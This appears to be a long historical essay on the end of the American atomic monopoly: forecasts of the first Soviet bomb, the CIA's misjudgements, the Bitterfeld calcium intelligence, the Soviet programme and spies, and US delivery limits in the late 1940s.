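| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort and secrecy | 1950 to 1965 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
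| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | Perhaps two years | 1947 |
| December 1945 | Scientists' conference in Denver | Three to five years | 1948 to 1950 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | Five years | 1951 |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950 to 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 1953 or later |
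| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least four years, and possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
| June 1948 | Groves, in the *Saturday Evening Post* | At least ten years from Japan's surrender, even with American blueprints | 1955 or later |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA, to Truman | Mid-1950 "remotely possible", mid-1953 most probable | 1953 |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | 1951 |
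| November 1948 | William Laurence, journalist | About four years | 1952 |
| 24 August and 20 September 1949 | CIA | Mid-1953 still most probable | 1953 |

The Denver scientists were right, as the Soviet test came three years and eight months after they met. Compton, who was one of them, was much less worried by 1948. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". Six years later he told a government hearing that this had been "a bad guess".

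### How the official estimate got worse

ORE's first forecast took up one paragraph of a paper on several kinds of Soviet weapons. ORE warned in the paper that any projection of Soviet production over ten years was "at best educated guesswork". The earliest date in the forecast, the start of 1950, was only four months too late. Over the next two years the analysts moved towards the latest date, and their projections became, in Steury's words, "more precise but less accurate".

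The analysts had learned little that justified the change. In December 1947 ORE wrote that it could not estimate a probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman the following July, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, though it reported no new information that affected the December argument. It did report that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which may have encouraged the analysts to expect a late bomb. It also reported that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than they had thought. The analysts therefore raised their forecast of the number of Soviet bombs, to no more than 20 in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950, but they did not change their dates for the first one.

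In July 1948 the CIA expected the monopoly to last until mid-1953, another 60 months. The Soviet Union tested its bomb after about 14, so the CIA had overestimated the remaining time by a factor of more than four. Even the earliest date it gave was ten months too late. The error looks smaller if the monopoly is counted from Hiroshima, because the CIA's prediction implied a total of almost eight years and the actual total was four. But officials in 1948 could only use the time that was left. An official who planned to build up the stockpile and deliver an ultimatum in 1951 would have thought he had two years to spare, when in fact he would have been more than a year too late.

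The way the analysts reached the two dates shows where the error came from. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, explains that the engineers who led his section would work out the shortest time a job could take and then judge how far it would slip. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one American scientists had started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Americans had needed about 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". They later supposed that the Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, which moved the limit to mid-1950.

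In fact the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. At the American pace, a bomb would have followed in the second week of August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. Steury argues that American experience was not a valid timeline for the Soviet programme, but it gave a good estimate of the shortest possible time. The wrong starting date explains most of the earliest forecast's ten-month error. The other 36 months of error came from the additional delay the analysts expected.

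### Why the analysts expected a delay

The main reason was an apparent shortage of uranium. Before the war uranium had few uses besides yellow pigment, so nobody had searched for it thoroughly. Groves's purchasing organisation, the Combined Development Trust, controlled 97 percent of the known supply, according to Gordin. ORE inferred Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, and the British committee also relied on the shortage for its forecast. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. In July 1949 American agencies still thought the Soviet Union was getting 470 to 700 tons of uranium oxide a year from Eastern Europe and East Germany, and only 100 to 150 tons from its own territory.

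Small uranium reserves were a weak reason to expect a late first bomb, even if the analysts had estimated them correctly. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviet Union already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 436 tons of uranium. By Lowenhaupt's figures, two Hanford-sized reactors needed about 200 tons in total to start. Each ton of fuel would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so 8 kilograms would take 20 to 40 tons. A shortage would have limited the number of bombs the Soviet Union could make, but there was enough uranium for the first.

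ORE also trusted export controls. Steury writes that the controls restricted sales of equipment for uranium production after April 1946, and attributes them to COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated limits on strategic exports to communist countries. But historians usually date COCOM to 1949. The confusion probably comes from Lowenhaupt's memoirs, which Steury used. Lowenhaupt recalled that "we in the U.S." had put vacuum pumps on the "COCOM" list in April 1946. The quotation marks around COCOM are his, and he was probably using the later name for an American list.

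The list stopped a Soviet order for pumps in New York. In 1947 the American command in Germany also blocked deliveries of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. In March 1948, analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Lowenhaupt later doubted that anyone could say how much the controls had slowed the programme, if at all, but he was sure they had pushed Soviet industry to learn to make more of its own equipment.

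Groves had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and American businessmen confirmed it. Houghton recounts a conversation of May 1945 in which a DuPont official described Soviet workers at a Moscow ammonia plant letting machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June, industrialists gave a government committee estimates for each of the main American processes:

- Plutonium: the president of DuPont, which had built Hanford, thought a similar plant would take the Soviets at least four or five years if they had the basic plans.
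- Electromagnetic separation of uranium: the president of Westinghouse thought a full plant would take at least three years, with help from German scientists.
- Gaseous diffusion of uranium: the vice president of Union Carbide thought a plant would take at least ten years without American knowledge.

The United States had built all three kinds of plant at once, but a bomb needed only one. DuPont's minimum for plutonium, the material the Soviets used, was four or five years from June 1945, or mid-1949 to mid-1950, which was close to right. In his 1948 article, Groves instead emphasized the 12,000 construction drawings for the gaseous diffusion plant, and calculated that the blueprints for the rest of Oak Ridge would cover about 500 acres. Houghton calls this "mirror-imaging", the assumption that a rival will do things as one's own side did. Groves also seems to have ignored the help that Soviet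 spies could give, and ORE still denied in 1950 that they had given any.

By the summer of 1949 the analysts had better intelligence, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. A State Department note on the interagency estimate of 1 July 1949 claimed that "positive reliable intelligence" now supported what had been educated guesses. This intelligence showed the Soviet Union was starting to produce heavy water on a large scale. Heavy water slows the neutrons in a reactor, which allows natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Very pure graphite does the same, but the analysts had not heard even a rumour that the Soviets had any. The note estimated that if the Soviets used only heavy water, they would have their first bomb no earlier than mid-1951. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the plutonium for the 1949 bomb came from a graphite reactor.

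In the same note, R. Gordon Arneson mentioned signs that the Soviets had finished a chemical plant for extracting plutonium. This would have suggested that a bomb was close, and the analysts took it into account when they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. But Arneson added that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war. He thought the forecast leaned towards caution because military planners wanted to be safe, so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

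Few people in ORE worked on the question. A small nuclear group issued periodic status reports, but Steury found that none of the office's roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Most of its analysts followed Berlin, the Italian elections and Soviet intentions in general. The office was also badly informed about what the rest of the government knew. On 9 September 1949 the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman a report whose leading hypothesis was "an atomic explosion on the continent of Asia", according to History News Network. On 20 September, the same day Vannevar Bush's panel sent the air force its findings on the Soviet test, ORE repeated that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953.

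### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence of the size of the Soviet programme came from a former I. G. Farben chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 one of its engineers came forward in Berlin and reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January other sources had confirmed the project and put the figure at twice that. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to remove impurities.

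Calcium can turn uranium fluoride into uranium metal by removing the fluorine. The calcium has to be very pure, because even a trace of boron left in the metal would absorb neutrons and could stop a reactor. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million. Lowenhaupt's section asked what else so much pure calcium could be used for. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes, whereas Bitterfeld was to make 360. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since wartime Germany had used about 25 tons a month of calcium and its alloys in radio tubes and railway bearings. But none of these uses required distilled calcium. The Americans usually made their own uranium metal with magnesium, which was cheaper.

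By the end of 1947 there was strong evidence that the plant at Bitterfeld was supplying calcium to the Soviet atomic project. A source with access to the plant's records produced papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where a German team under Nikolaus Riehl was making uranium metal. Frank Spedding, a uranium expert at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, analysed a sample of the calcium and found it pure enough for atomic work. A British agent at Bitterfeld supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box.

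The analysts could use the calcium to estimate how much uranium the Soviets might be planning to produce. A ton of calcium can free at most about three tons of uranium from uranium tetrafluoride. Thirty tons of raw calcium would yield about 25 tons after distillation, enough for 75 tons of uranium if none was wasted. The analysts estimated 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month. At 60 tons, the Soviet Union could have filled two Hanford-sized reactors in less than four months, and then produced more than the 500 tons a year needed to keep them running.

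The report of 1 June 1947 concluded that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors, but added that their estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size and that the programme was "not proceeding well". The estimates still conflicted in mid-1949. The Soviet stock of 680 tons of distilled calcium was enough to produce 1,500 tons of uranium metal, while the ore estimate was probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts settled on a smaller programme with a single reactor, using either graphite or heavy water.

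Burr writes that ORE failed to consider the Bitterfeld evidence, and Steury finds it incredible that the office paid so little attention to it. But the 1947 report discusses the calcium, and Lowenhaupt recalls that his group used its calcium figures in the 1948 and 1949 estimates as soon as it produced them. The analysts used the evidence, but believed the geology when the two conflicted. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris", while Steury suggests that scientists accustomed to hard data were uncomfortable with reports from agents. The geological data were less reliable than they looked, because a survey can only include deposits that someone has found.

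The quantity of calcium showed only how much uranium the Soviets planned to make, so the analysts could not have got a date from it. A change in the purity limits was a better clue. In November 1946 the Soviets had sent Bitterfeld limits taken directly from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts supposed that Soviet physicists had been experimenting with a partial model of a reactor, but the physicists had been learning from the working reactor, whose start the analysts had dated too late.

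In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, and his American colleague Charles Campbell planned to prolong the monopoly by contaminating the calcium with boron, which they called Operation Spanner. They chose boron enriched in boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, so that a very small amount could ruin a batch of uranium. The Americans provided the boron. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for a year. Welsh's agent would have had to add much more boron to the raw calcium for enough of it to survive later distillation, and he refused because he thought the Soviets would catch him. The Soviets tested their bomb before anyone had used the boron, and it went back to an American storeroom.

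### Hillenkoetter's defence

Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, wrote to Hillenkoetter on 29 September 1949 about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" on the Soviet bomb. He meant the estimates of uranium supply that relied on prewar geology. Hillenkoetter was less critical before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October. According to Burr, he called the mistake an "error of a few months" and said, "I don't think we were taken by surprise".

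This is true only if one counts from mid-1950, and even then the CIA was off by ten months. Hillenkoetter had told Truman in July 1948 that a bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, read out the 1949 estimates, which still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called this a "very bad mis-estimate" and said that Hillenkoetter had given him no assurance that the country would have an adequate intelligence organisation.

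Representative Chet Holifield defended the director, Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets had found the best way to make a bomb without help, and Hillenkoetter responded by praising Soviet science. Part of the answer came out a few months later with the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos.

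### A case in forecasting

Gordin, who has present-day forecasts of technologies such as advanced AI in mind, points out that predicting when the monopoly would end should have been relatively easy, because there was only one serious rival and the Americans already knew how to build the bomb. He attributes the failure largely to secrecy and vague questions.

People with more secret information tended to predict a longer monopoly. Groves knew how large the American plants were and how much of the world's known uranium he controlled, which gave him good reasons to expect the Soviets to have trouble. But there were exceptions. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and he and Seitz predicted five years. Many of ORE's nuclear analysts came from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, but their forecasts were much shorter than Groves's.

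Gordin also argues that forecasters meant different things by "having a bomb", such as knowing how to make one, operating a reactor, carrying out a test or building up a stockpile. In October 1946, ORE predicted that the Soviets would develop a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. That forecast is fairly accurate if it meant regular production, because the Soviets did not make bombs in quantity until 1953. The 1948 memorandum referred to the first completed bomb. Part of the apparent decline in accuracy may therefore come from a change in what the analysts were predicting.

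The vagueness also made it easy to keep repeating the same number. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, each time counting from the current date. The CIA's estimate of mid-1953, made in a memorandum of July 1948, was also five years away. The forecasts seemed more reliable than they were because so many people gave similar figures, though their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

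The physicists' shorter forecasts came closer, but Gordin thinks this was partly luck. The obstacles that Groves emphasized, including the uranium shortage and ruined industry, did slow the Soviets more than the physics did. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's ability to force a poor country to put the bomb ahead of everything else. Gordin may be too harsh on Bethe and Seitz, who had said that a country's incentives should be assessed along with its scientists, technology and uranium.

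Soviet statements did not help the forecasters. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, Molotov said that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Soviet leaders had a reason to exaggerate, since an enemy who thought they already had bombs might hesitate to attack. Anyone who believed Molotov would have concluded that the time for a preventive war had already passed.

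## How the Soviet Union built the bomb, and what its spies added

When Molotov claimed in November 1947 that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, the Soviet Union had one experimental reactor and almost no plutonium. Its leading scientists knew a great deal about how the Americans had made their bombs, but they were still building the plants to produce the material for their own.

### From a small laboratory to a crash programme

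In 1939 and 1940 the Soviet physicists Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published papers on the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), they then calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, but Germany invaded in June 1941 before they could publish the result. The war stopped most nuclear research, and Igor Kurchatov, who later directed the bomb project, worked on protecting ships from magnetic mines.

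That autumn a spy in London passed on the findings of the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who had concluded in July that a bomb could be made with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Holloway identifies the spy as John Cairncross, while Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, names Donald Maclean. The Soviet government did not act on the findings for a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information.

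In September 1942, Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible, and Kurchatov took charge of the project early in 1943. It stayed small for the rest of the war. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists, according to Shamberg. The government had also started mining uranium in Tajikistan, with a goal of 4 tons of uranium salts a year. A graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes of uranium, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). At its target rate, the mine would have needed more than 12 years to supply one.

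In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people. Three months later the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, and on 20 August Stalin signed a decree that made the project a crash programme. The decree created a special committee of nine people under Beria, and an agency called the First Chief Directorate to manage the new plants. Kurchatov was one of two scientists on the committee. The other, Pyotr Kapitsa, soon withdrew after complaining to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score.

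In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country, but officials now called the bomb "Problem Number One" in internal documents.

### Uranium, Germans and prisoners

At the time of the decree, nobody in the Soviet government knew where the uranium would come from. The most useful early find was 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Khariton and a colleague had discovered that spring hidden in the town of Neustadt while searching the Soviet zone of Germany. Kurchatov later said it had saved a year in building the first reactor. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons from another part of the future Soviet zone.

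Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had access to an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia but did not expect much from it. In 1946 prospectors found much larger deposits on the German side of the same mountains, the Erzgebirge. Others searched for uranium and mined it in the Soviet Union.

Official figures for 1951 show how much of the work was digging and building. More than 600,000 people were then involved:

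- about 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany;
- more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union;
- more than 200,000 were working in construction;
- about 100,000 were working in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium works and similar places.

The American programme had employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. The comparison is not exact, because by 1951 the Soviet Union was building a stockpile, not just its first bomb. Many of the Soviet labourers were forced to work on the project. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book on the project, describes the supply of prisoners from the labour camps as unlimited.

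The Soviet Union also brought in about 200 German specialists. Many of them worked on enriching uranium, but the Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, too late for the first bomb. Nikolaus Riehl's group was more useful because it made the uranium metal for the reactors. After the 1949 test, Riehl became the only German named a Hero of Socialist Labour, the country's highest civilian honour.

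### The two timetables

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor on 25 December 1946, with Beria watching. Beria was unimpressed. He asked, "Is that it?" and wanted to know how he could be sure it was working. The first production reactor, in the Urals, started in mid-1948. Holloway recalls that technical problems closed it for a year, but the stoppage was probably shorter, because the first bomb test came only 14 months after the reactor started.

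| Interval | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| From full political commitment to the first reactor | Under 3 months (September to 2 December 1942) | 16 months (20 August 1945 to 25 December 1946) |
| From the first reactor to the first production reactor | Almost 22 months (to 26 September 1944) | About 18 months (to mid-1948) |
| From the first production reactor to the test | Under 10 months (to 16 July 1945) | About 14 months (to 29 August 1949) |
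| From the first reactor to the test | 957 days, or about 31 months | 978 days, or about 32 months |

The first row makes the Americans look faster than they were, because Enrico Fermi's group had been working towards a reactor long before September 1942, the date Ord gives for the government's major commitment. Still, most of the Soviet delay came before the project had a reactor, when it was short of uranium. Kurchatov's programme took only three weeks longer than the American one to get from a running reactor to a bomb test.

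The CIA's analysts had expected a uranium shortage to keep the Soviet Union well behind this pace. The shortage was real, but much of the delay it caused had already occurred by the end of 1946. Evidence of when the reactor started would have helped the analysts more than a better estimate of Soviet ore reserves.

The close match was partly luck. Kurchatov's country was poorer than the United States, but he had a description of the American bomb, and these differences roughly cancelled out. The Soviet test came years earlier than Washington had expected, but later than Moscow had planned. According to Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, it missed the target date that the Soviet government had set in 1946 by 20 months.

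### What the spies supplied

Historians have identified four Soviet spies who worked at Los Alamos during the war.

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had joined the British atomic programme in 1941 and came to Los Alamos in 1944. He supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also knew about enrichment, because he had worked on the theory of how to control the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge.
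- Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old American physicist when he decided to help the Soviet Union. Ord credits him with describing the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium.
- David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on information about the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeezed the plutonium evenly, and about the initiator, which supplied neutrons to start the chain reaction.
- Oscar Seborer, an army technician with some training in electrical engineering, worked on the circuits that fired all the detonators at the same moment. Nobody has found a record of what he passed on.

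Seborer's name was not public until Klehr and Haynes (2019) used FBI files to identify him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. In 1955, a lawyer who had been his link to the Soviets told an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The *New York Times* later reported that Seborer had probably known more than the other three and had played a crucial role in the Soviet success.

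Carr (2020), a historian at the Los Alamos laboratory, rejects this in *Oscar Seborer*. Carr points out that Seborer was almost certainly not on the scientific staff, so the rules allowed him only the information he needed for his job. He would have learned about the firing circuit and perhaps how to assemble the bomb, but nothing about producing plutonium. The lawyer's remark is weak evidence that he knew more, because a lawyer could easily have called a circuit diagram the formula for the bomb. Carr considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of the four. Fuchs worked alongside the physicists who developed implosion and could attend meetings that covered every division's work.

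Older accounts include another physicist, code-named Perseus, but Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet intelligence invented him in the 1990s to protect Hall, who was still alive. Ord credits Perseus with passing on summaries of 237 secret research papers in the spring of 1943. If those summaries were real, someone else must have supplied them.

### How Kurchatov used the information

Kurchatov first saw the British findings in late 1942 and reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. In 1943 he learned two things that changed the direction of the project. Intelligence showed that the British and Americans were planning to use natural uranium in their reactors. In 1940 Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium was mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons, and they had correctly calculated that such a reactor would need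 enriched uranium. They now reconsidered the problem and almost immediately saw that natural uranium would work if they arranged it in lumps in a lattice. Kurchatov also learned that such a reactor would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb.

Kurchatov could tell almost none of his colleagues where these ideas came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he would propose a promising line of research or make a suggestion at a seminar, and the physicists would then investigate it themselves. Some believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Others admired his scientific intuition, for which he became famous. His reports on the intelligence, which became available only after the Cold War, show how much of this intuition came from knowing what the Americans were doing, according to the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994).

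Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory from 1946, was one of the few who saw the material. He and Kurchatov based the first Soviet bomb on a report from Fuchs. Khariton later told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. They also knew that it worked, whereas a new design might fail and put them in danger. Scientists told a story that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed, then used the same list to hand out honours when it succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows what the scientists believed was at stake for them.

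### How much time espionage saved

The usual estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly dates a bomb built without it to 1951 or 1952, which would mean a saving of 16 to 40 months. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the saving is very hard to measure because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves.

Ord traces the two-year figure to the writer Richard Rhodes, who based it mainly on when the Soviets learned about plutonium. They learned of it from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have had to wait until August 1945. But they could not have used all 29 months. They had only a couple of tonnes of uranium in 1943, and The New York Review of Books notes that a graphite reactor would have needed much more than they could get. The early warning allowed Kurchatov to plan a reactor and begin research on it, but not to build it.

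The description of the bomb itself may have saved more time. But the bomb could not be tested without plutonium, and the plants produced it slowly. After the August test, they did not have enough for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, or for a third until 28 December. If Khariton's group could have designed an implosion bomb on its own by the summer of 1949, Fuchs's description would have made no difference to the date of the test.

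The Soviets probably could not have tested a bomb by 1949 without espionage. Plutonium made in a reactor contains an isotope whose nuclei sometimes split on their own, and the neutrons this releases make the plutonium unsuitable for a gun-type bomb. Fuchs told the Soviets about this before they had any plutonium to measure. Without his warning, they might have spent years preparing a plutonium gun and discovered the mistake only after their production reactor started in 1948. Los Alamos needed about a year to develop a working implosion bomb after it abandoned its own plutonium gun in the summer of 1944. A similar delay would have pushed the Soviet test into 1950 or later.

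This supports the usual estimate but does not prove it. Two Soviet physicists, Georgi Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, so someone might have suspected that plutonium would do the same.

Espionage did much less for the slowest parts of the project:

| Step | What espionage could do | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | Show that natural uranium and plutonium would work | Confirming the physics |
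| Finding ore | Reveal that the Americans and British were buying up the world's supply | Prospecting and mining |
| Building reactors | Suggest a layout | Making very pure graphite and uranium metal, then constructing and running the plant |
| Producing plutonium | Describe chemical methods | Operating the reactor for months and processing radioactive fuel |
| Designing the bomb | Supply a tested design | Making the parts and checking the calculations |

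The uranium from Neustadt shows how important ore was. If Kurchatov was right that it brought the first reactor forward by a year, and the later steps would otherwise have slipped by the same amount, then one find by a search party saved about as much time as all the spies together did by the lower estimate.

The participants had reasons to favour one side of this argument. In the early 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed to be the real creators of the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) replied in *The Khariton version* that the physicists had built it, but Khariton also wrote that the Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and suggested giving him a medal. Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage helped the scientists "a lot more than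 they were willing to acknowledge", because it kept them away from false leads. This is plausible for the choice of plutonium and implosion, but it does not make Khariton wrong, since the spies could not have built a reactor.

### What the Soviets learned without spies

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of its bomb project, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry Smyth. General Groves had commissioned it because he expected many scientists to return to universities after the war and talk about their work. A published account would show them what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed more. The report explained how the Americans had separated isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out implosion.

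Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have helped most countries more than it helped the Soviet Union, which already had much of the information. The Soviets used it mainly to confirm what their spies had reported. But the first edition contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission absorbs so many neutrons that it can shut a reactor down. The Americans had not meant to reveal this, so they removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that the problem must be important.

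The destruction of Hiroshima revealed that a bomb could be built, which was more valuable information. Before then, any government that started a large project risked spending a great deal of money and getting nothing. Suppose a project would cost 100 and a bomb would be worth 300. A government that puts the chance of success at one in four expects to get back only 75, so it should not start. Once it knows that another country has built a bomb in a few years, the same project looks like a good investment.

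Soviet spies had been reporting since 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and in the summer of 1945 they gave an approximate date for the American test. These reports did not persuade Stalin to give the project first priority, partly because Beria did not trust them. Stalin made it the first priority two weeks after Hiroshima, which had proved that the physics worked and made the bomb much more important to him.

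### Why secrecy gained so little time

Groves's security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read people's mail, but Wellerstein points out that they did not catch any spies there. Fuchs confessed in Britain in 1950, more than three years after leaving Los Alamos. The FBI came to suspect Hall but never had enough evidence to prosecute him. It had no sign that Seborer was a spy until the mid-1950s, by which time he was living in the Soviet bloc.

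These men were hard to catch because their normal jobs gave them access to the secrets, so they did not need to break into anything. Ord also finds that Soviet recruiters rarely offered scientists money, preferring to appeal to their ideals. Limiting what each person knew restricted what Seborer and Greenglass could give away, but it could not have stopped Fuchs without also stopping him from helping to design the bomb.

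Secrecy sometimes gave information away. Flerov noticed during the war that papers on fission had stopped appearing in American, British and German journals, and concluded that all three countries were working on a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so. Shamberg does not think the letter was decisive, but it matched what the spies were reporting.

After the war many American scientists argued that the only real secret had been that the bomb would work, that Hiroshima had revealed it, and that other physicists could discover the rest for themselves. Wellerstein explains that Groves and other well-informed generals sought only to delay a Soviet bomb. They thought secrecy would force a rival to spend more money and time rediscovering industrial techniques, and that the extra time would be valuable.

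Groves's argument was reasonable, but his secrecy did not protect the design long enough to matter. Ord, who studied this history for its lessons about technologies such as AI, estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after the Americans or British had them. Fuchs's detailed description of the bomb reached Moscow in 1945, about four years before the Soviet Union had enough plutonium to build one. Secrecy may have gained more time on the industrial processes, because the spies supplied less about them and Soviet engineers had to work out most of the details themselves.

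Stolen information could also be wrong. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, describe a secret 1952 history by Hans Bethe, Fuchs's former superior at Los Alamos. Bethe concluded that the early American ideas about a hydrogen bomb, which Fuchs had known, were mistaken on every important point, and that a Soviet programme based on them would have failed. Hirsch and Mathews think a rival could have learned more from the fallout of a successful test. British scientists worked out the key to a hydrogen bomb this way, by analysing debris the Americans had given them from a 1955 Soviet test.

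## What the United States could have done with its bombs

People who wanted a preventive war or an ultimatum assumed that American bombs could defeat the Soviet Union, or at least that Stalin would think so. Hardly anyone outside the government could check this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

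The United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures the Department of Energy (1993) eventually published. The figures are listed by year only, but the later ones are probably for the middle of each year, because Battle counts about 50 bombs in June 1948 and 292 in June 1950, close to the department's 50 and 299 for those years. If so, the United States had 170 bombs about two months before the first Soviet test.

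The Atomic Energy Commission added only 4 bombs in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a study of how the country learned to manage its nuclear forces, attributes the slow start to a lack of concern about the Soviet Union and says the pace picked up only after the Czech coup and the Berlin blockade. Concern about the Soviet Union cannot be the whole explanation. If there were already 50 bombs in June 1948, most of that year's increase came before the blockade. Fissile material was also scarce, and new designs that made better use of it were not proven until the tests at Eniwetok in the spring of 1948.

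### From storage to target

An early atomic bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, and the Commission kept its bombs in pieces in the United States. The historian David Alan Rosenberg writes in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Few people knew how to do it. For the Bikini tests of 1946, the air force had trained ten officers to assemble, load and drop the weapon. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out the attack, planned on taking 45 days to get ready for war.

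The United States had few aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. According to Rosenberg, it had 22 atomic-capable B-29s in 1947 and only about 30 by the end of 1948. These were enough to deliver all the bombs it had in 1947, but to deliver all those it had in 1948, some crews would have had to survive one mission and fly another. Spare parts were so scarce that mechanics took stored B-29s apart to keep others flying, and in 1949 only 44 percent of Strategic Air Command's aircraft were ready for combat.

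The B-29 could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return. It needed bases in Britain, Egypt or Asia, and Battle describes how poor these bases were. The area around Cairo and Suez had only one runway longer than 7,000 feet, and planners doubted that it could take a fully loaded B-29. They called the 6,000-foot runways in Britain "inadequate". Transport aircraft would have had to fly the dismantled bombs overseas, but in 1948 many of these aircraft were carrying supplies to Berlin.

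Using foreign bases also required permission. Under a secret agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use atomic weapons without the other's consent. Britain gave up this veto in December 1947, according to the reference site American Foreign Relations. Truman still needed British airfields after that.

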